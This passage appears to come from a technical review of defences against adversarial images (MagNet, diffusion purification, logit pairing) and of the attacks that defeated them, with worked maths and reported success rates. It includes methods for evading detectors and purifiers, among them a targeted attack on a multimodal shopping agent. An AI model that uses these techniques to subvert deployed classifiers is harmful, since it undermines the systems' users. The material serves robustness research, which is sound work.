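This is the $L_1$ distance for $p = 1$ and the $L_2$ distance for $p = 2$. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.20, 0.90 and 0.40, and the copy has 0.25, 0.80 and 0.40. The error is 0.15 for $p = 1$ and about 0.11 for $p = 2$.

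As in feature squeezing, the threshold depends only on clean images. For MNIST, Meng and Chen used two such detectors, one for each value of $p$, and let each reject at most 0.1% of clean validation images. For CIFAR-10 they used one, with $p = 1$ and a limit of 0.5%.

Some adversarial images have a small reconstruction error, so the CIFAR-10 version adds two detectors that compare the classifier's predictions on the image and on its copy. This is close to what feature squeezing does, with the autoencoder as the squeezer. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two lists of probabilities $P$ and $Q$:

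$$JSD(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $D_{KL}(P \parallel M)$ is the sum over the classes of $P_i \log (P_i / M_i)$. The divergence is 0 if the predictions agree exactly and about 0.69 if the network is certain of one class before reconstruction and of another afterwards.

This detector can miss a change when the network is very confident. Suppose there are two classes, with logits of 20 and 5 on the image and 12 and 5 on the copy. Softmax gives the first class a probability above 0.999 both times, even though its lead has fallen from 15 to 7. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 10, the probabilities become 0.82 and 0.67, which differ enough for the detector to register the change. The two CIFAR-10 detectors use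 temperatures of 10 and 40.

The reformer replaces the image with the autoencoder's copy, which ideally keeps the content of the picture and loses the perturbation. Later defences use diffusion models for this step. On clean images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks that start from test images

MagNet did very well in its first tests against attackers who did not know about the defence. Meng and Chen counted a success when MagNet either rejected an adversarial image or classified it correctly. On MNIST, the success rate was above 99% for nine of ten attacks and 92% for the tenth. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 76.3% to 100%.

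In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained MagNet with the published settings and could not match these figures. They also tested an attack that penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so it tends to alter a few important pixels and leave the rest alone. They computed the perturbations on the undefended network, with no knowledge of MagNet, yet about 90% of the MNIST images and 80% of the CIFAR-10 images evaded MagNet, compared with 10% and 52% for the usual Carlini and Wagner attack.

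Making the autoencoder larger did not stop the attacks. With 256 filters per layer instead of 3, and with added divergence detectors, the best attack on MNIST still succeeded 66.3% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the larger autoencoder raised the highest attack success rate from 79.8% to 93.7%. Perhaps an autoencoder that reconstructs the image more accurately also reproduces more of the perturbation.

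Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet would stop an attacker with full knowledge of it. When they ran an attack through the reformer, every resulting image fooled it. They regarded this as close to unavoidable, because the classifier and its defence together form a new classifier, and any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples. They proposed instead to make the defence unpredictable to a "grey-box" attacker, who knows the design and the training data but not the trained parameters. MagNet therefore holds eight different autoencoders and picks one at random for each input.

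In the MagNet paper's test, an attack aimed at one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about zero if MagNet picked the same one, and left accuracy above 90% otherwise. When MagNet picked at random from eight autoencoders, accuracy was 80% to 82%. This is the expected result, because the attacker guesses wrong seven times out of eight, and seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%. The test therefore shows how random selection performs against an attacker who targets one autoencoder, but it gives little evidence about an attacker who targets all eight at once.

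Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, took that route. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for one perturbation that would fool all of them, expecting it to fool the defender's unseen autoencoders too. Their loss has three parts: the size of the perturbation, a term that favours the target class after each reformer, and a penalty for each detector,

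$$\ell_d(x') = \sum_j \max\left(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\; 0\right)$$

where $D_j$ is the detector's score and $\tau_j$ its threshold. The penalty disappears once the image passes, so the attack spends no further effort on that detector. For a safety margin, they set their own thresholds to reject 1% of clean images, ten times the defender's rate.

| Network | Success rate | Average $L_2$ perturbation |
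|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST, MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

The attacker chose a random target class each time and could make perturbations of any size. MagNet had a modest effect, making the attacker change the images by 37% more on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10.

### Out-of-distribution images reverse the order on MNIST

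Sehwag and colleagues ran their usual white-box PGD attack with random targets and added the distance between the image and its reconstruction to the loss. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10. The target success rates were as follows.

| Source of the starting images | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32.3% (in-distribution) | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 90.1% (in-distribution) |
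| ImageNet | 0.8% | 92.5% |
| VOC12 | 0.8% | 96.9% |
| Internet photographs | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 93.9% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, the attack worked slightly better when it started from out-of-distribution photographs than from CIFAR-10's own images, and it did badly only when it started from digits. On the MNIST network, the attack rarely worked from out-of-distribution images, and digits were the only reliable starting point.

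The design of the CIFAR-10 autoencoder largely explains the first result. The autoencoder has three layers of 3×3 filters and does not shrink the image, so each output pixel depends only on a 7×7 patch of the input. It can learn what small patches of a photograph look like, but it cannot distinguish a ship from a mushroom. Photographs of any subject share edges, shading and smooth areas with CIFAR-10 images, and the autoencoder can copy these features.

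MNIST patches are much more uniform, mostly plain black with an occasional piece of a white stroke. The MNIST autoencoder was trained on few of the greys and textures that fill a photograph, so it reconstructs them badly. Sehwag and colleagues found that the reconstruction distance of OOD inputs tended to be around ten times MagNet's threshold. An attacker who starts from a digit is already below the threshold and only has to avoid raising the distance too far, whereas one who starts from a photograph has to reduce the distance by about 90% and reach the target class with the same small perturbation.

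### How much of the gap a perturbation can close

An autoencoder's range, $R$, is the set of all images it can output. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) distinguish an image's distance to the nearest member of $R$ from its reconstruction error, which is its distance to the autoencoder's copy. The error is never smaller than the distance to the nearest member, because the copy is also in $R$. The two are equal for every image only if the autoencoder always returns the nearest member, which real autoencoders need not do.

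Now let the attacker change $x$ into $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$. The triangle inequality holds that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ and on to the copy of $\tilde{x}$ is therefore at least as long as going from $x$ straight to that copy, which is at least as long as the distance from $x$ to the range:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, R) \;\le\; \lVert x - ae(\tilde{x}) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \delta \rVert + E(\tilde{x})$$

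Rearranged, this gives a floor under the error of the attacked image:

$$E(\tilde{x}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{dist}(x, R) - \lVert \delta \rVert$$

For example, the threshold might be 0.05 and a photograph might lie 0.50 from the autoencoder's range, both measured as the average absolute difference per pixel on a 0 to 1 scale. An attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.3 can reduce that distance by at most 0.30, and only if every pixel moves the full amount in the right direction. The reconstruction error is then at least 0.20, four times the threshold, so no such attack can pass. For a digit that lies 0.03 from the range, the lower bound on the error is below zero, so the inequality rules out nothing.

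The factor of ten does not by itself make the attack impossible, because the gap between the distance and the threshold must also exceed the budget. If the threshold were 0.02 and the distance 0.20, a budget of 0.3 could in principle cover the gap. At ten times the threshold, the gap is nine thresholds, which exceeds 0.3 only if the threshold is above about 0.033. Sehwag and colleagues do not give the threshold, and they measured the reconstruction error, which may be larger than the distance to the range. The success rates of 0.7% to 1.2% also show that the attack was possible for a few photographs. For the rest, it is unclear whether no solution existed or PGD failed to find one. In either case, getting past the detector uses much of the budget and leaves little for choosing the class.

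The in-distribution figure of 32.3% is probably also too low. Carlini and Wagner reached 99% from the same kind of image with less knowledge of the defence, although they had no per-pixel limit. Their average perturbation had an $L_2$ norm of 2.25, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a norm of 8.4. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it tends to change most pixels by the full amount. On a digit, that turns much of the black background grey, which a reconstruction detector should detect. An attack that changed fewer pixels might do better within the same per-pixel limit.

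### Darker images get through more often

Sehwag and colleagues also moved the pixel values of the OOD images close to zero before the attack, so that the images resembled the black background of most MNIST digits. The attack's success rate rose from 0 to as much as 12%.

The inequality explains why this helps. A photograph with an average brightness of 0.5, dimmed to a tenth, differs from a plain black image by 0.05 per pixel on average. If the autoencoder can produce plain black, which it should after training on digits, the dimmed photograph lies at most 0.05 from the range, well within the budget of 0.3. The attacker still has to make the reconstruction look like the target digit to the classifier, using strokes only about 0.3 brighter than the background. This may be why the rate stopped at 12%.

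A dimmed photograph of a mushroom is just as far outside the classifier's ten classes as the original, but it gets past the detector more easily. MagNet's near-zero figures on MNIST therefore depend more on the brightness and texture of the starting images, which the attacker can choose, than on their being out of distribution. The twelve per cent figure came from this one crude adjustment. A serious attacker would more naturally choose letters or simple symbols drawn in white on black, which none of the five OOD sources contains.

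### A second test with the same autoencoder

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, provide a partial check on the CIFAR-10 results. One of the six detectors they tested was an autoencoder with MagNet's structure. They used it only to reject inputs, without a reformer, and put it in front of a different CIFAR-10 classifier. Their threshold let 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass, which makes it stricter than MagNet's original setting. The attack minimised

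$$\lambda \cdot D_h(x) + \ell_{xent}(f(x), T)$$

where $D_h$ is the reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets how much weight evading the detector gets relative to reaching the target class $T$. Song and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the best result, with a budget of 8.

| Source of the starting images | Unmodified images that pass (Song and colleagues) | Attack success (Song and colleagues) | Attack success (Sehwag and colleagues) |
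|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 53.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| VOC12 | 56.1% | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| Internet photographs | 93.6% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Uniform noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |

In both studies, most photographs pass the detector and most digits are rejected. The column for unmodified images shows that the detector is a poor test of an image's content, since it passed 93.6% of the internet photographs, almost the same share as for CIFAR-10's own images. Every attacked image that passed the detector also reached the target class, so the ordinarily trained classifier behind it added no resistance.

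The results for digits fit the inequality. A budget of 8 is only 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale, about a tenth of the MNIST budget, so it is too small to close even a moderate gap. White strokes on black have sharper edges than almost anything in CIFAR-10, and the autoencoder presumably blurs them.

The two results for Gaussian noise, 0% and 93.9%, contradict each other. Sehwag and colleagues' noise differs from flat grey by about 40 levels per pixel on average, and a budget of 8 can reduce that by at most 8. If their autoencoder had smoothed the noise to plain grey, the average error would have been at least 32 levels, above any sensible threshold, so it must have reproduced much of the noise. A network that never shrinks the image can do that, but a separately trained network of the same design may not. Song and colleagues' stricter threshold would widen the difference. Until someone repeats the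 test with both autoencoders, neither figure reliably shows how MagNet handles noise.

### Reconstruction error as a test of familiarity

MagNet's detectors rely on the assumption that an autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail completely, even for inputs far from all the training data.

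Their proof concerns linear autoencoders, which use only multiplication and addition. Training makes such a network project every input onto the few directions in which the training data vary most. Let the columns of $V$ be those directions, at right angles to each other and of length one, so that $V^T V$ is the identity matrix. The copy of an input $a$ is then $a V V^T$. For any input that is a combination of those directions, $a = cV^T$,

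$$a V V^T = c V^T V V^T = c V^T = a$$

The copy is perfect however large $c$ is. Suppose the training data are points on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The autoencoder learns to project onto the line through them. It turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.71, but returns (100, 100) with no error. A detector based on this error would reject (1, 0) and accept (100, 100), even though (100, 100) is much farther from the training data.

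Image autoencoders are not linear, and pixel values have limits, but Bouman and Heskes found similar gaps in practice. They trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched its internal representation for points with low reconstruction error. One decoded image shared some features with the three digits but looked like none of them. Its reconstruction loss was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had a loss of 8.47. The effect did not appear in every run and depended on the choice of digits and the random starting point of training, so passing one test doesn't show that a detector is free of such gaps.

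Yamaç and colleagues trace many of these failures to autoencoders that can output too wide a range of images. An autoencoder that has to reproduce several classes may also learn to reproduce mixtures of them. One trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, for example, may copy a 1 quite well. They therefore add perturbed images to the training and reward the autoencoder for copies that are close to the clean image and far from the perturbed one. Their guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the training perturbations reach, so an adversarial image from elsewhere could still evade the defence.

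This suggests that an attacker could find a better starting image by searching for one than by picking a dataset. Bouman and Heskes propose that defenders use PGD to find anomalies that the autoencoder reconstructs well, and an attacker with white-box access could run the same search. An image found this way starts below the detector's threshold, as a digit does, so the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget to reach the target class. Sehwag and colleagues took their OOD images from fixed sources, so the 0% to 1.2% they measured on MNIST does not apply to an attacker who searches first.

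## Diffusion purification: regenerating the image before classification

The main modern version of MagNet's reformer replaces the autoencoder with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The model trains on ordinary images with varying amounts of random noise added, and learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

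Nie, Guo and colleagues turned this into a defence called DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). DiffPure adds a moderate amount of noise to the submitted image to mask any perturbation, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. It requires neither retraining the classifier nor training the diffusion model on adversarial examples. Unlike MagNet, DiffPure has no detector, so a CIFAR-10 classifier always assigns an image of a mushroom to one of its ten classes.

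### How much noise to add

After $t$ noising steps, the submitted image $x$ has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The image fades while the noise gets stronger. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as this continues. The proof holds for any two distributions, however, so the noise also makes cats more like dogs, and mushrooms more like both.

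The next table shows this for a common noise schedule of 1,000 steps, in which the variance added per step rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, but the table uses the 0 to 255 scale throughout.

| Noising steps | A perturbation of 8 shrinks to | Black-to-white contrast of 255 shrinks to | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.0 | 253 | 14 |
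| 100 | 7.6 | 242 | 41 |
| 300 | 5.0 | 160 | 99 |

After 30 steps, the noise is less than twice the size of the perturbation, so much of the perturbation may survive. After 300 steps, the perturbation is almost gone, but so is much of the image, and the model has to generate the missing detail. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) warns that the result may then drift towards the wrong class. DiffPure uses the equivalent of 100 steps for CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet.

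Comparing single pixels makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a denoiser also uses the neighbouring pixels. If independent noise has a standard deviation of 41 at each pixel, its average over an 8×8 patch has a standard deviation of only about 5. A perturbation that brightens the whole patch still shifts that average by 7.6. Smooth, wide changes should therefore survive noise that hides speckled ones.

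### Attacking through the noise

Researchers usually report a purifier's robust accuracy, the share of attacked test images that the system still classifies correctly. Nie and colleagues measured it using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, robust accuracy was 70.64%, compared with 89.02% accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4, robust accuracy was 40.93%.

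The purifier's noise differs on every run, so a gradient from one run may mislead an attacker. Attackers usually average the gradient over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. Computing the gradient can also take too much memory, because the purifier runs a large network many times in a row. Nie and colleagues avoided storing all the steps by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation, but numerical errors in the solution can weaken the attack.

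Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient directly through a denoising run with fewer, larger steps. They ran PGD for 200 steps, averaged over 20 random runs, on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84% under this attack, compared with 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, was 24.06%, compared with 75.59% under an attack that used a substitute gradient.

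The straight-through estimator worked well against feature squeezing but is a poor choice against diffusion purification. The likely reason, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), is that a diffusion purifier changes even clean images substantially, so an attacker can't usefully assume that it returns its input.

GDMP steers the denoising to keep the output close to the submitted image, but Lee and Kim found that this steering helped the attacker. Without it, GDMP's robust accuracy was 38.44%. The version that preserved the image's structure most closely raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% but cut robust accuracy to 6.88%. A more faithful copy probably keeps more of the perturbation, as with MagNet's larger autoencoders.

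Randomness accounts for much of the remaining protection. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version, robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that these defences mainly evade the attack through randomness and have little ability to remove perturbations.

### Repeated submissions and smooth perturbations

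If a defence is random, an attacker can also submit the same image again. If an adversarial image gets through one time in ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent submissions will succeed. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) therefore objects to tests that purify each attacked image only once.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) is the most thorough re-evaluation. It found and corrected errors in the gradient code of earlier attacks, then scored DiffPure under several rules. *ADBM* (2024) had also computed the gradient through the whole purification process. The table shows DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 with the same large classifier design.

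| Test | Attack | Scoring rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One purification | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD through shortened denoising | One purification | 51.13% |
| *ADBM* | Full gradients | As in *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Any error in 10 purifications counts | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority vote over 10 purifications | 39.45% |
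| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency attack | Majority vote over 128 purifications | 3.13% |

Part of the fall from 45.83% to 17.19% comes from the stricter scoring rule rather than the improved attack. A defender who can purify each image several times recovers a good part of the loss by majority vote.

The low-frequency attack removes that protection as well. It passes the image through a chain of learned smoothing filters, which spread each change over neighbouring pixels. The patch calculation suggests that noise cannot hide this kind of change. A measure of visual similarity, rather than a per-pixel budget, limits the attack, so its 3.13% is not directly comparable with the other rows. On ImageNet, the attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 0% for all three classifiers tested.

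MimicDiffusion generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as a guide, but an attacker can evidently still steer the generator through that guide. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues used corrected gradients to reduce it to 25.78% under a majority vote.

### What happens to an out-of-distribution image

These CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests all start from ordinary test images and count any wrong answer as a successful attack. The 2019 comparison by Sehwag and colleagues came three years before DiffPure, and no later study appears to have attacked a purified classifier starting from OOD images and measured how often the classifier output the attacker's chosen class. The closest is *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023), which combines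 diffusion denoising with randomised smoothing but studies whether a system can detect attacked OOD images.

In principle, a purifier given an image of a mushroom could turn it into something like a CIFAR-10 frog or return a slightly altered mushroom.

A small example shows what the first outcome would mean for an attacker. Suppose a diffusion model has trained on two images of 100 pixels each, one all black and one all white. A perfect model always returns one of the two, nearly always black if the noised copy is darker than mid-grey on average and white if it is brighter. Given a plain mid-grey image, it is equally likely to return either. Suppose the attacker then brightens every pixel of the grey image by 8. After 100 noising steps, the average brightness has moved by 7.6 and the noise in that average has a standard deviation of 4.1, so the model returns white about 97% of the time.

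The same perturbation doesn't change the outcome for the black image, whose average is still about 113 levels below mid-grey. A purifier that always regenerated a familiar image could therefore make some OOD images much easier for an attacker to use than test images. The grey image is an extreme case because it lies exactly halfway between the two classes, whereas a dark grey image would mostly turn black.

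Real models are less drastic at the noise levels in use, and the evidence mostly favours the altered mushroom. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) ran DiffPure with a diffusion model trained on the wrong dataset. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The budget was 8, and the attacker did not know about the purifier.

| Images and classifier | Purifier trained on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
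|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 89.58% | 89.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.50% | 69.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 61.98% | 61.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.00% | 40.00% |

A purifier trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes barely changed clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 81.00% with the purifier and 81.66% without any defence. Chen and Lu argue that diffusion purifiers push unfamiliar images towards the closest training images, but if that were the main effect here, the purifier should have ruined classification. A simpler explanation is that the mismatched purifier changed the images less and so left more of the perturbation in place. However, the round figures for the mismatched purifiers suggest small samples, and the shift between these two datasets is mild.

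Some results suggest otherwise. When Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet photographs, diffusion purifiers reduced the classifier's accuracy about twice as much as their own purifier, which uses no diffusion. *BridgePure* (2024), a method for stripping protective noise from images, also transfers poorly between datasets. The reported accuracy was below 60% for all nine kinds of protection when the purifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and then used to clean CIFAR-100 images. That purifier learns from pairs of protected and unprotected images, so it may fail for reasons that don't apply to DiffPure.

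Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They placed purifiers trained on ImageNet in front of a model that reads both images and text, and gave it pages from a mock web shop and photographs containing a lot of writing. One purifier lowered accuracy by only 3.0 percentage points on the shop pages and 4.0 on the photographs, so it can hardly have turned the letters into fur or leaves. The 4.0-point loss was measured with a vote over 20 purified copies. Averaging the scores of four copies instead raised the loss to 10.8 points, so individual copies do garble some text. Shrinking the photographs to the diffusion model's own resolution lowered accuracy by 35.7 points.

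Lin and colleagues also ran a targeted attack, which is closer to what an attacker with an OOD image would need. The attacker altered the photograph of one product by up to 64 levels per pixel so that the model would choose that product over the one the user had asked for. The model chose correctly on 87.5% of pages when the attacker ignored the purifier, and on 57.5% when the attacker optimised through it. A variant with more noise did better, at 80.8%. The altered photographs came from ImageNet, so this was not an attack from an OOD starting image, although the pages as a whole looked nothing like ImageNet.

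The implications for OOD attacks are conjecture. If purification leaves the mushroom looking like a mushroom, the attacker only has to make the perturbation survive the added noise, which smooth perturbations seem able to do. Attacks that start from OOD photographs should then succeed about as often as attacks that start from test images. They may succeed more often, because the undefended CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 study was much less confident on OOD images than on CIFAR-10 images, which leaves less confidence for a perturbation to overcome.

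Gaussian noise may behave differently. The noise images in the 2019 study had a standard deviation of 50 levels. After 100 noising steps, the combined noise would have a standard deviation of about 63, while the diffusion model is trained for 41 at that step. The model would probably remove part of the excess and turn the rest into picture content, so noise is the source most likely to end up resembling something familiar. Running DiffPure on unmodified images from the five OOD sources would be an easy first check.

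## Adversarial logit pairing: training clean and perturbed images to score alike

Feature squeezing, MagNet and diffusion purification process the image and leave the classifier unchanged. Other defences change how the classifier learns, and the best known is adversarial training, which trains it on perturbed images. By early 2018 this had worked on small images, but no one had shown that it worked on ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported a large improvement on ImageNet from adding one term to the loss that penalises the network for giving an image and its perturbed copy different logits.

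In ordinary adversarial training, the network learns that a photograph of a cat and its perturbed copy both belong to the class "cat", but nothing in the loss links the copy to that photograph rather than to any other cat. Kannan and colleagues hoped that pairing the two images would push the network towards features that matter, such as the position of the ears, and away from the meaningless ones an attacker exploits.

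### The pairing term in a three-class example

For a batch of $m$ training images $x_i$ with perturbed copies $\tilde{x}_i$, adversarial logit pairing minimises

$$J + \lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(z(x_i),\, z(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $z(x)$ is the list of logits for image $x$, $L$ measures how far apart two lists are, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. For $J$, Kannan and colleagues added the cross-entropy on the clean images to the cross-entropy on the perturbed ones. For $L$, they used the $L_2$ loss, taken here as the sum of squared differences.

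Suppose a clean image has logits of 2, 1 and −1, its perturbed copy has logits of 1.2, 1.1 and 0.3, and the first class is correct. The logits differ by 0.8, −0.1 and −1.3, so the pairing term, the sum of the squared differences, is 0.64 + 0.01 + 1.69 = 2.34. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it adds 1.17 to the loss. The cross-entropies of the two images are 0.35 and 0.84, so $J$ is about 1.19. The penalty therefore roughly doubles the loss, even though the network still narrowly classifies the perturbed copy correctly.

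The network can lower this penalty by ignoring the perturbation, as intended, but it can also shrink all its logits. If it divides them by ten, the predicted classes stay the same and the pairing term falls a hundredfold, to 0.023, but confidence on the clean image drops from 0.71 to 0.38. The cross-entropy term penalises that drop, so the outcome depends on the balance between the terms. Sehwag and colleagues later attacked a network trained with logit pairing. Its mean confidence on ImageNet images was 0.28, compared with 0.71 for an ordinary ImageNet network in the same study. The two networks also differ in design and image size, but the gap is in the direction that smaller logits would produce.

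### Clean pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues wanted to know how much of the benefit came from the penalty itself, so they also tried it without any perturbed images. In clean logit pairing, each pair consists of two random training images, usually from different classes. If a cat has logits of 2, 1 and −1 and a dog has 0, 3 and 0, the pairing term is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The network can't make these two lists equal and still tell cats from dogs, so it can only reduce the term by keeping both sets of logits small.

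Logit squeezing penalises that size directly, through the norm of each image's logits. For the cat, the $L_2$ norm is $\sqrt{4 + 1 + 1}$, or about 2.45.

Both variants appeared to work, which surprised their inventors. On MNIST, a network trained with logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under a white-box PGD attack, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean pairing reached 39.1%, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training. These networks also trained on images with added Gaussian noise, which by itself raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST from almost zero to about 25%.

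Clean pairing and squeezing were attractive because they add almost nothing to training time. Adversarial training with a $k$-step attack takes about $k$ times as long as ordinary training, because each step requires another pass through the network.

### The ImageNet claim

Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial training alone gave 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack, and adversarial logit pairing raised this to 27.9%. The correct class was among the network's top five answers for 55.4% of the attacked images, up from 10.3%. In black-box tests, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 46.7%. Training took about six days on more than 50 graphics processors.

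Each figure is the lowest accuracy over a set of attacks that differed in number of steps and in whether they aimed for a random class or the least-likely one. All were targeted, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by confusing two similar breeds of dog. The perturbation budget went up to 16 and the step size up to 2, and no attack ran for more than 10 steps.

In a ten-step attack, a pixel that moves by 2 per step needs eight steps in the same direction to use the full budget of 16. If the gradient's sign is misleading in three of the ten steps, the pixel moves seven steps one way and three the other, and ends up only 8 from where it began. An attack this short therefore works well only if the loss slopes steadily towards the target class.

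### More steps remove the protection

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The released test code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 reduced accuracy substantially. They then ran their own version of PGD, with the same budget of 16, until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

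With random target classes, the attack made the network assign 98.6% of images to the target class and left 0.6% correctly classified. When any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack, accuracy was 0.1%. An ordinarily trained network also scored roughly 0% at the same perturbation limit, so the pairing had slowed the attack without making the network more robust.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images to see why the attack needed so many steps. Around some images, the loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and the loss was unusually low close to the image. PGD follows the local slope, so bumps send it in the wrong direction and flat stretches give it little to follow. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) treats the small gradients near the starting point as a form of gradient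 masking.

Engstrom and colleagues also point to two choices in the training. First, logit pairing includes the classification loss on clean images, which a network can reduce without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training minimises the loss only on the worst perturbed images the training attack can find. Second, the training attacks were targeted, meaning that each looked for a perturbation that leads to one chosen wrong class. Such attacks are weaker than untargeted ones, which look for whatever perturbation raises the loss on the correct class most.

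Engstrom and colleagues privately contacted Kannan and colleagues, who accepted the result but said the published figures came from unreleased models. The 0.6% and the 27.9% therefore describe different networks. The released network had also learned to classify from clean images only and used perturbed images only in the pairing term, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. How the unreleased networks would have performed against a 1,000-step attack is unknown, but results from an attack of at most 10 steps are weak evidence that they would have withstood it.

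### What survives a thorough attack

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all the logit pairing methods, including the recommended combination, in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained most of the networks themselves and attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset. On the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the perturbation budget was 76.5 for MNIST (0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale) and 16 for the other datasets.

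They made the attack stronger in two stages. They first used more and larger steps, going from 40 steps of size 2.55 to 200 of size 50 on MNIST, and from 10 steps of size 2 to 400 of size 4 on the other datasets. They then restarted the attack 10,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on the other datasets, each time from a random point within the budget, and counted an image as robust only if it survived every restart. The table shows accuracy at each stage.

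| Dataset | Training | Default attack | More and larger steps | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Clean pairing | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
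| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial pairing (released network) | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |

Clean pairing and squeezing had mostly kept the attack from finding adversarial images that still existed. Larger steps help because they carry the attack over small bumps in the loss. Restarts help because, around some images, only a few starting points lead to success. If one starting point in 1,000 works, 100 restarts will succeed about 10% of the time, and 10,000 restarts almost always.

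A gradient-free attack is one of the usual checks for gradient masking, but it would have missed much of the problem here. When Mosbach and colleagues tried the one that Uesato and colleagues had used against other defences, the squeezed MNIST network kept 54.1% accuracy, more than under the improved PGD attack without restarts. The gradient-free attack estimates the slope by sampling nearby points, so it probably gets stuck on many of the same bumps.

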